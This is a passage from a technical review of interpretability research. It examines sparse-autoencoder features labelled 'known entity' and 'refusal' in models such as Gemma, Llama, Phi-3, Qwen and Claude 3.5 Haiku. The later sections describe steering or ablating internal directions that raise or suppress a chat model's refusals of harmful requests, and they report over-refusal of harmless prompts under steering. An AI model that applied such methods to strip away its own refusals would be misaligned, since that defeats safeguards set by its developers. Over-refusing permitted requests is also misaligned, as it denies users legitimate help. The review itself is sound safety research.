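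Ferrando and colleagues write in their paper that this "suggests that models might have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of the model's own capabilities. They write instead that it "shows that models can have self-knowledge" in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper. The experiments support the more cautious wording much better.

### Sorting names by what the model can answer

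Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata lists attributes for each name, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They had Gemma complete a sentence about each attribute. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

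This method improves on the usual way of labelling features because the researchers first tested which names the model could answer questions about correctly. The names also appear in identical sentences, so a feature can't separate known names from unknown ones just by responding to language about ignorance.

However, a player still counts as known if the model gets his birthplace and team right but his birth date wrong. The sorting is based on whether the model can give correct facts about a name, not on whether it can answer a particular question. Ferrando and colleagues also concede that the model may guess some attributes correctly, or may have learned facts about a person that they didn't ask for.

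### Choosing the two features

For each feature in every layer, the researchers looked at the last token of the name and calculated how often the feature fired on known and on unknown names. The difference is the separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.7. The unknown score is the same difference with the sign reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

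A feature might separate players well and cities badly, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their worst score over the four types of name:

$$\text{known entity feature} = \arg\max_{l,j}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $j$ the feature and $t$ the type. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 for players, films and songs but 0.2 for cities, while another scores 0.5 for all four. The first has the higher average, but this rule picks the second. The researchers also dropped every feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, to make sure the selected feature was specific to names.

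The winning pair of features in Gemma 2 2B behaves much as its labels suggest. The known feature fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown feature fires on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown feature also fires on "Michael Joordan". Most readers would know who is meant, and current models probably would too. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three of them and found that they reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the intended public figure. An easy test would be to ask Gemma which team Joordan played for. If it can answer, the feature is responding to the odd spelling rather than to missing knowledge.

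### Songs from after the cutoff

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues ran 283 song titles through the models. The songs were all released after the models' training data ended, so they should all be unknown entities.

| Model | Unknown feature fires | Known feature fires | Neither fires (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% | 10.6% |

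The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown feature misses almost half of the songs in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activate neither feature. Some of these misses are due to the test itself, because new songs often reuse old titles or common phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues allow for overlap with the training data. But a common phrase would make a title look familiar without giving the model any facts about the new song. The misses are therefore roughly what one would expect if the feature detects unfamiliar names, and are harder to explain if it detects missing facts.

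The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the features might only track how predictable each token was, since the last token of a famous name is easy to predict ("Jordan" after "Michael"). On a large sample of web text, they correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were all between 0 and 0.067, which the researchers called negligible.

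For the known feature in Gemma, that is too quick. When a feature is simply on or off, its correlation with another quantity is

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ are the average predictability with the feature on and off, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of predictability. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens, which makes the square root about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then means that the tokens it fires on are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Real activations vary in strength, so this is only approximate, but it isn't a small difference.

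Predictability, the simpler explanation, might account for part of the known feature, but it explains the unknown feature poorly. In the same calculation, the unknown feature's correlation rounds to 0.000 in Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama it has the opposite sign from what that explanation predicts.

### Making the chat model decline

The steering experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues added a feature at the last token of the name and at the markers that follow the question. They then searched the replies for standard phrases about lacking information.

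Without steering, the model declined some of the questions. Adding the unknown feature made it decline nearly all of them, for all four types of name. Adding the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, the researchers plotted the average effect of their ten random features.

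These steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues list the model's replies about a player called Leo Barnhorst at a range of steering strengths. With no steering, the model said he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it declined to answer, and at 400 it said it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, which is inside the range they chose for the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player, although their list contains basketball players. By 800 its replies began with stray characters and got his surname wrong. This is only one question, but it suggests that the effect doesn't simply grow with steering strength.

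A different intervention avoids oversized pushes. For a feature direction $d$ of length 1, written as a row of numbers, the researchers changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this change, no layer can write anything along $d$. Removing the unknown feature's direction this way greatly reduced refusals. This is stronger evidence than the pushes because it shows that the direction matters when the model runs at its normal scale.

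The result is imperfect evidence, though, because the change applies to every token and every layer, it also weakens any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$, and the ten random features are a control only for the pushes.

In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the results were similar but weaker. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, and adding its "known entity" feature didn't lower that rate.

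### Looking up the facts

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features affect the way the model retrieves facts. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run with a known name into a run with an unknown one and measures how far this restores the right answer. They found a rough sequence in which early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract attributes from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA".

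The later heads pay more attention to a name when the model knows it. Adding the unknown feature reduces that attention even for a known name, and adding the known feature increases it. To check this, the researchers compared each feature's effect with that of ten random features, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of random features, out of ten, that had a significantly weaker effect:

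| Model | Known feature (raises attention) | Unknown feature (lowers attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the top unknown feature in Gemma 2 9B, although the second-ranked one in that model beat nine of the ten. The pushes on the Gemma models were at most a quarter as strong as those in the refusal experiment, which makes this result easier to trust.

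The features seem to be part of fact retrieval, because they help determine how strongly later heads look up facts about a name. The component reading predicts this, but so does self-representation, since information about whether the model has any facts about the name would be useful at that point.

But a model could benefit from recognising names without representing anything about itself. *Localising recognition*, an online post about GPT-2 Small, traces how a neuron in the first layer comes to fire on familiar word pairs. An attention head focuses on the previous token if the two words commonly go together, and spreads its attention over several tokens if they don't. The neuron responds to this difference. The post suggests that this keeps unfamiliar pairs from activating the stored patterns of familiar ones.

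A list of pairs that GPT-2 recognises, generated using the mechanism, included "Tom Brady" and "Chicago Tribune", but also "electrical flowers" and "Pope Anna". The mechanism is much simpler than whatever Gemma has by layer 9, but it shows that a network can have something that looks like a "known entity" detector before it has retrieved any facts.

### Asking the model whether it knows

Declining a question uses knowledge implicitly, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, using prompts such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no" and varying the name and type of entity. They measured the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". Adding the unknown feature for known names lowered this difference, and adding the known feature for unknown names raised it, but they describe the effect as slight. Even without steering, the model leaned towards "Yes"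 for names it didn't know.

This counts against the self-representation reading. If the network represents whether it knows someone, its answer to a question about that should depend heavily on the representation. The model has a feature that separates the names fairly well, but its answer barely uses it. More capable models also overclaim. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up control names.

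Another weakness is that the question is only about the model. A feature meaning "this player is obscure" would make "Yes" less likely, and so would one meaning "I have no facts about this player". Researchers could separate the two by also asking whether a keen basketball fan would know Wilson Brown. If adding the unknown feature reduces the probability of "Yes" to that question by the same amount, the feature is probably about the player's obscurity.

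### A different feature labelled "unknown"

The feature that predicts wrong answers comes from a different model and search than the unknown entity feature, though the two are easy to confuse. Ferrando and colleagues found it in Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, using an SAE trained on layer 13 of 18. They read activations at a marker just before the answer rather than at the name, and again ranked features by their worst result across entity types. They left out basketball players because the model declined to answer almost all questions about them.

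Its AUROC of 73.2% is respectable for a single feature, and the tokens it promotes also concern unknown things. But a general concept of missing information would explain these results as well as the news reports among its top-activating contexts. The model might apply that concept to a question about an obscure song much as it does to a police report.

A feature that marked only obscure names could reach the same score. The AUROC of an on-or-off feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between its firing rates on wrong and right answers. If 75% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones concerned obscure names, the feature would score 0.5 + 0.46/2 = 0.73 without carrying any information about whether a particular answer was right.

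The text reading and the self-representation reading therefore remain possible, as does a component reading in which the feature makes hedged wording more likely. The character reading is also possible, because Ferrando and colleagues measured the feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A related worry is that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness, as the subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) states. A model can recall something about a name and still get the answer wrong.

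### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar mechanism and showed how it can fail. The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that imitate what the model's MLPs compute. They traced which features contributed to the first word of a reply.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that fire on almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it. For Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude says basketball.

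The interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting them for Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, unlike in Gemma 2 2B, where refusal was near-total. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

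The researchers then asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, those features stayed off and Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

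The label "known answer" is wrong for Karpathy, because the feature is active but the model doesn't produce a right answer. "Familiar name" would have been correct for all three people. The false answer seems to arise from the difference between the two labels, because recognising the name suppresses Claude's default refusal and nothing checks whether the particular fact is there.

The "can't answer" features are better candidates for the character reading. They depend on the format of a dialogue with an assistant. When the researchers gave Claude the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without that format, it continued with "pickleball". The network presumably had the same information about Batkin in both cases, but only the dialogue included an assistant who could say it didn't know.

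### Famous athletes and small Polish models

The Karpathy case is a single example. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared familiarity with knowledge more systematically, using four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish chat models. He tested them on names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. He prompted the models to say in one sentence who or what each name was.

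Brzezinka didn't use SAE features. One of his tools was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The others measure how evenly activity is spread over the neurons in an MLP. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, its share of the activity and the overall concentration are

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If four neurons are equally active, the IPR is 0.25, and its inverse, 4, is the effective number of active neurons. If their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the IPR is about 0.58, which gives about 1.7 effective neurons. The other measure of spread is the entropy of the neurons' shares of the total squared activation.

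All measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For athletes, the better of the two spread measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984, and the probe did even better. Brzezinka then had another language model grade five answers about each famous athlete:

| Model size (parameters) | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | Fully correct in all 5 answers (of 42) | Key facts right in all 5 (of 42) | Key facts right in at least 3 (of 42) |
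|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The probe is near its ceiling in every model, while the number of athletes the model gets fully correct rises from 0 to 19. The smallest model can therefore distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, even though it can't reliably describe any of the famous ones.

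The strict count makes the gap look larger than it is. It treats an answer cut off by the length limit as an error, and it requires all five answers to pass. Brzezinka notes that when the small models fail, they mostly identify the person correctly but invent achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. By the most lenient count, the largest model gets 41 of 42 athletes right. Many of these athletes might well count as known under the rule Ferrando and colleagues used, which requires two correct attributes.

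So the study is strong evidence that recognising a name is different from answering questions about it accurately, but much weaker evidence that the models recognise famous names they know nothing about.

### What the familiarity signal tracks

Invented names look odd, which could make them easy to detect regardless of what the model knows. Brzezinka therefore also compared famous athletes with real but obscure ones. The spread measures separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.971 to 1.000, so odd names can't be the main explanation. Some of the signal does come from the names themselves, though, because the same measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.699 to 0.824. Both groups are about equally unfamiliar, so measures that tracked only familiarity should score about 0.5.

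The wording of the question also mattered. A probe trained on one kind of name usually worked on the others, but some probes trained on cities scored much lower on other kinds, in one case 0.637 on athletes. The prompts for cities asked "what is" instead of "who is". When the wording was the same for both, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities, although probes trained on cities still transferred less well. Ferrando and colleagues used the same prompt frame for every type of name, so they could have missed a similar dependence on wording.

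A harder test is whether activations distinguish right from wrong answers among the famous athletes alone, where familiarity is roughly constant. The probe's AUROC varied widely, from 0.584 to 0.929, across the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side. In three of them, it was no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. With only 42 athletes, this doesn't rule out a signal for correctness, but the results are far from the near-perfect signal for familiarity. They are also a reason to be suspicious of the 73.2% for Gemma's "unknown" feature, which came from names that differed in familiarity.

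A measurement taken before the model answers may be too early. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that when models have the relevant knowledge, their internal signal that an answer is true depends mostly on information flowing from the question. When they lack that knowledge, the signal depends on patterns in the answer they have generated. If that is right, some of the information about an error doesn't exist until the model has begun to make the error, so a feature that fires on the name couldn't carry that information.

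Brzezinka reports that comparing the meanings of five sampled answers predicts errors better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so familiarity could again explain much of the result.

### Familiarity that the model doesn't act on

A model can also contain the familiarity signal and make almost no use of it, as Bielik does. Brzezinka's audit found only two refusals and one hedged reply in its 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented ones. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model given the same instruction, refused in all five answers for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model didn't refuse in all five answers for any of these athletes.

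The self-representation reading also requires later computation to use the information, and Bielik's output shows hardly any sign of that. A researcher can detect the information with a probe, but the model still writes biographies of people who don't exist. Gemma-4-12B comes closer, since its refusals roughly follow familiarity. Even so, it refused consistently on 7 of the famous athletes and was fully correct on another 7, by the strict count. On the other 28, it neither refused every time nor got everything right.

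The Gemma comparison gives some support to the idea that the signal is specific to the model. The famous athletes and musicians on Brzezinka's list are mostly famous in Poland, and the signal for these groups was clearly weaker in the Gemma models than in Bielik, while for writers and cities it was about as strong. By the strict count, the larger Gemma model also did worse on the athletes than the largest Bielik model (7 fully correct against 19), though the smaller one did about as well as the 4.5-billion-parameter Bielik model (3 against 2). A signal that tracked fame in the world would be the same for every model, but this one seems to depend on what each model has learned.

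Brzezinka is the study's only author, the graders all came from one family of models, and the spread measures used the most favourable of the four settings he tried on the smallest model. More importantly for the labels in this report, a probe can use any direction that separates the names, while an SAE feature is one particular direction. Nobody has shown that Ferrando and colleagues' known entity feature would fire on an athlete whom the model recognises but misdescribes, though the Karpathy example makes it likely.

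### How much of the self-knowledge label survives

The answer depends on what one thinks the feature responds to. It could respond to the name itself, because those tokens often occurred together in training, or to facts that the model has already recalled from the name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows that the second option is at least possible. It takes two prompts that differ only in the name, subtracts one activation vector from the other, and reads off the tokens that the difference promotes. For Tesla, these tokens relate to alternating current, and for Curie, to radioactivity, but for a fictional name they are only fragments of the name.

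A feature that summarised whether the model had found such facts would carry information about the model's own processing, and could fairly be described as "self-knowledge". A feature for familiar tokens would only correlate with whether the model had found them. In Gemma 2 2B, the recognition features peak around layer 9, while the two main heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20, so the features can't reflect the result of that extraction. At best they predict it, perhaps from facts that earlier layers have already attached to the name.

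The misspelled Joordan, the missed songs and the Karpathy error are all easier to explain if the features respond to the name. Overall, the component reading fits best, with familiarity activating the component. The plain text reading fits poorly because these features fire on bare names in sentences with no mention of ignorance. The character reading is also unlikely for features that were present before chat training created the assistant, although that training evidently connected them to the assistant's refusals.

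The features may still represent the model itself in a narrow sense. They depend on what the particular model has learned, affect whether it looks for facts, and slightly affect what it says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this knowledge awareness may be specific to factual recall and needn't imply any other kind of self-knowledge. A defensible label would be "familiar name", with a note that familiarity influences refusal. Someone who used the feature to detect false answers would catch many about invented athletes but could miss false answers about familiar ones, such as the false claim that Lewandowski won a world title.

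## Features labelled as refusal

Chat models also decline some requests that they could carry out, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon, because developers train them to. Researchers have looked for the SAE features involved, which they usually call "refusal features". Most of the methods used to find these features could have picked out features for something else, so a "refusal feature" may not represent the model's own refusing, even though the name suggests that it does.

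### Four meanings of "refusal"

Suppose a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. I could explain how the weapon got its name." A feature labelled "refusal" could track at least four things in this exchange:

| What the feature tracks | Where it should fire |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful | On "Molotov cocktail" and at the end of the request, even if the model goes on to answer |
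| The text contains a refusal | On "I can't help with that", and on the same words in a novel or an email |
| Refusal words are coming next | On the markers that open the assistant's turn, and again just before "can't" |
| The model has settled on refusing | From those markers to the end of the reply, including the offer to explain the name |

A feature for upcoming refusal words and a feature for a settled refusal should both fire on the markers before the reply, so those markers are a poor place to tell them apart. The rest of the reply is more useful, because the model's offer to explain the name contains no refusal words even though the model is still refusing the original request.

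### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the request with the last marker before the reply. They used three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, and worked with whole activation vectors instead of SAE features. At each position, they averaged the vectors for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

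$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

Models answer some harmful requests, and they refuse some harmless ones, often because of a word like "kill" in an innocent question. These requests help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, the vectors were grouped by harmfulness. On average, those for answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful group, and those for refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the last marker, just before the reply, this was reversed (in Llama 2, only in the later layers), so the vectors were grouped by the model's decision.

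The pattern in the averages is less consistent for individual requests. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a classifier, it correctly marked 78.5% to 100% of the refused harmless requests as harmless. For harmful requests that the model had answered, it was right 93.9% of the time in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2, where chance is 50%. A better cutoff might improve these figures. For now, there is good evidence that models refuse requests that their activations represent as harmless, but much less consistent evidence that they answer requests represented as harmful.

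Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which is low but still higher than the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space of that size. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Researchers who only count refusals in a steering experiment could therefore easily mistake a harmfulness feature for a refusal feature.

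To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answer towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting that direction tended to produce "Certainly".

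This is good evidence that the refusal direction isn't a judgement of harm. It is also some evidence that the direction isn't a settled decision to refuse, because "No" is a cooperative answer here. The direction may simply favour negative openings over positive ones, since it affects the choice between "No" and "Certainly" even when neither would be a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also think it mainly encodes surface-level refusal signals. Of the four meanings, this is closest to "refusal words are coming next".

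### Choosing features from a single refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 of the SAE's 24,576 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. The researchers then tested candidates by setting their activations to a high value and counting refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. Several features increased refusals, and the researchers chose feature 22373 because its effect was the strongest and most consistent.

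The search picks up features for anything present in the reply, which could include apology, politeness, the first person or the topic of weapons. One candidate turned out to be a feature for philosophy. The steering test then keeps the features that make the model refuse, but a feature for harmfulness could also pass. Neither step checks whether the feature fires on refusals in general. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the feature "mediates" refusal (changing it reliably changes the behaviour), not that it has a single meaning.

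He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used much the same method on two small Qwen3 chat models. They compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts only to choose the layer. To find the feature, they used one short exchange in which the assistant apologises and declines to help with hacking. They kept the features active on at least five of the assistant's tokens and chose the one that steered best.

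A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "As an AI". This measure includes stories whose hero says "I can't" and replies that decline for lack of knowledge, but it misses "That isn't something I'll help with". The same measure was probably used to choose the feature. If so, the method would favour features that produce these phrases over features for refusing in other words.

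### Choosing features by their effects

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used causal effect as part of their search for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, and took the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to the difference. They then estimated how much each of these features affected the first word of the reply, using "I" (as in "I cannot") as the sign of a refusal, and kept the top 20.

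Both steps were needed. Without the restriction to nearby directions, the top features in Gemma were often about things like creativity and programming syntax. The word "I" is a rough proxy for refusal, since compliant replies such as "I'd be happy to help" also begin with it.

To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven kinds of harmful request. They treated features that turned up for all seven as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and features specific to some kinds as harm features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm while harmfulness directions differ more. But this method would also label a feature for danger in general as "refusal", because it would turn up for all seven kinds. The two sets were also about equally close to the harmful-minus-harmless direction, with average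 cosine similarities of 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features.

Next, the researchers reduced the harm features' activations and measured the refusal features on the closing chat markers, where these are most active:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal features, harm features reduced | 48% | 51% |
| Drop in refusal features, random features reduced | 5% | 19% |
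| Drop in the probability of "I", harm features reduced | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I", random features reduced | 0.06 | 0.04 |

So the harm features do seem to act on the refusal features. However, the control may be weaker than its size suggests. The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, but the intervention multiplied each feature's activation by a constant, which has no effect when the activation is zero. Most SAE features have an activation of zero on any given token, so unless the researchers chose random features that were active on these prompts, most of the random set did nothing. Active features of similar strength would have been a better control.

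The experiment shows that the refusal features come between the harmful words and the reply, so they are part of refusing. But it doesn't distinguish a feature for upcoming refusal words from a feature for a decision to refuse, since both would come at that point.

### Subtracting what other answers share

The most selective method comes from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, who worked with two Qwen3.5 base models. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of refusal answers. They then subtracted its average on ordinary answers or on the model's own continuations of harmful prompts, whichever was higher:

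$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{refusal}} - \max(\mu_{\text{ordinary}},\ \mu_{\text{harmful}})$$

Suppose a feature for polite openings averages 4 on refusals, 3 on ordinary answers and 1 on harmful continuations. Its score is 4 − 3 = 1. A feature that averages 3, 0.5 and 0.2 fires less on refusals but ranks higher, because its score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Scoring features this way removes many that a search through one reply would pick up by accident. Subtracting the average on harmful continuations also removes features for the harmful topic, if they fire on those continuations.

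The method still favours features that respond to refusal text. The researchers used only four refusal answers, all fixed in advance, and the ranking gave extra weight to features whose activating contexts looked like refusals. The models may rarely have produced such answers on their own. Without steering, the larger model refused only 3.7% of the test prompts, although these were disguised harmful requests and probably harder to recognise than the prompts used for selection.

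Ding and colleagues also selected features that supported the harmful continuations. None of these overlapped with the refusal features in the larger model, and the overlap in the smaller one was 0.04%. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets have different roles. They may be right, but some of the separation comes from the method, because the subtraction had already penalised refusal features that were active during harmful answers.

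### Labels about caution

The automated labels for these features mostly don't mention refusal. Examples that Yeo and colleagues give for Llama concern safety and expertise in using products, safety and suitability, advertising and promotional content, and violence and its consequences. The passages that activate the features include "proceed with extreme caution" and "performed by a specialist only", as well as a sentence about someone who is normally allowed only one visit. Yeo and colleagues summarise several of the features as expressing caution or requiring approval. (The caption calls all the examples refusal features, but the accompanying text says that they include harm features, which could explain the one about violence.)

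Labels for harm features often match a word in the prompt. For instance, one labelled "risky behavior" fires on "overdosing". A feature like this might fire just as strongly on "kill" in a harmless question about closing a computer program. It would then represent only an alarming word, rather than the harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues found represented at the end of the request.

Chat training may explain why a feature for product warnings affects refusal. The dictionaries came from base models, and ordinary web text contains many warnings but few assistants declining requests. Chat training may have connected an existing feature for caution to the assistant's refusals, much as it seems to have done with unfamiliar names. The label "caution" would then describe what activates the feature in ordinary text, and "refusal" would describe its effect in the chat model. Intervention scoring,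 which tests a label against the steered text, would presumably give "refusal" the higher score.

Chat training may also have created a more specific refusal signal that the base dictionary can only approximate using features for caution. This would explain why the reconstructed refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original rose from 0.86 to 0.98 when Yeo and colleagues trained Gemma's SAEs further on chat data.

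Yeo and colleagues prioritize causal tests over automated labels, because a plausible label may have nothing to do with what the feature does. But a feature that represented caution could also pass those tests.

### What else changed under steering

If a feature represented only refusal, increasing it shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues tested this using Wild Guard (a collection of harmful and harmless prompts) and two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

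| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so it didn't lose these marks by refusing. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the model chose option C far more often than any other.

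O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. I doubt that refusal is the cause of the damage to those abilities, because in their own comparison, increasing the philosophy feature sometimes did even more damage. With that feature increased, the model's output included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Large changes to any feature in this SAE may cause the damage, in which case it isn't evidence about refusal.

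The experiments by He and colleagues have a similar problem. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, their feature raised Qwen3-4B's refusals from 68.5% to 95.0% on unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% on safe ones. With a random feature, the model almost never used a refusal phrase, even on unsafe prompts (2.3%). The researchers reasonably conclude that the choice of feature matters. But the random result also shows that pushing on a feature can disrupt the model's normal behaviour, and phrase matching counts gibberish as a non-refusal.

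Ding and colleagues used categories that make such failures visible. They adapted the method of O'Brien and colleagues to the larger Qwen3.5 base model and sorted its replies to disguised harmful requests:

| Reply | No steering | "Refusal" feature increased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90.3% | 65.0% |
| Coherent refusal | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Safe, but not a refusal | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| Broken output | 0.3% | 19.0% |

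In Ding and colleagues' test, harmful replies became less common, but so did refusals, and most of the apparent improvement was broken text. They were promoting a competing method, and the original method was designed for a chat model, so the result isn't strong evidence against feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini. It does show that a drop in harmful replies isn't evidence of more refusals. Their own method raised coherent refusals to 63.7%, though it suppressed harm features as well as increasing refusal features, and accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell from 50.0% to 45.4%.

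Side effects also depend on how researchers select features. Yeo and colleagues measured side effects while reducing the features they had selected, instead of increasing them. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 62.2% to 60.1%. When they used the features whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, it fell to 23.2%. So a feature can activate very differently on the two kinds of prompt and still be needed for ordinary arithmetic. In Llama, however, reducing the features selected this way lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

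### Taking part in refusing and representing it

Several of the features above help determine whether the model refuses. A feature that represented an ongoing refusal would also make available to later computation the information that this model is refusing now. That information might help the model offer an alternative, stay consistent when the user rephrases the request, or answer correctly when asked whether it has just declined.

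A few unusual inputs would help to separate the possible meanings:

| Input | Harmful request | Refusal text | Refusal words coming | Settled on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model translates a letter that declines an invitation | Silent | Fires on the refusal | Fires just before it | Silent |
| The model refuses a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer program | Silent | Fires on the refusal | Fires just before it | Fires |
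| The model declines a harmful request by changing the subject | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| A researcher inserts a refusal into the assistant's turn after a request for a pancake recipe | Silent | Fires on the refusal | Fires partway through | Silent at first |

The translation is a particularly good test because the model writes a refusal without refusing anything. A feature that fires as strongly there as in a real refusal is responding to the words. Refusals of harmless requests rule out features for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues used them this way, but not with SAE features. None of the methods for choosing SAE features compared activations across inputs like these.

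A refusal inserted by a researcher is informative only if the model would otherwise have answered the request. A transformer's activations at a token depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the model would have written the same refusal itself, all its feature activations are the same whether it wrote the words or a researcher inserted them.

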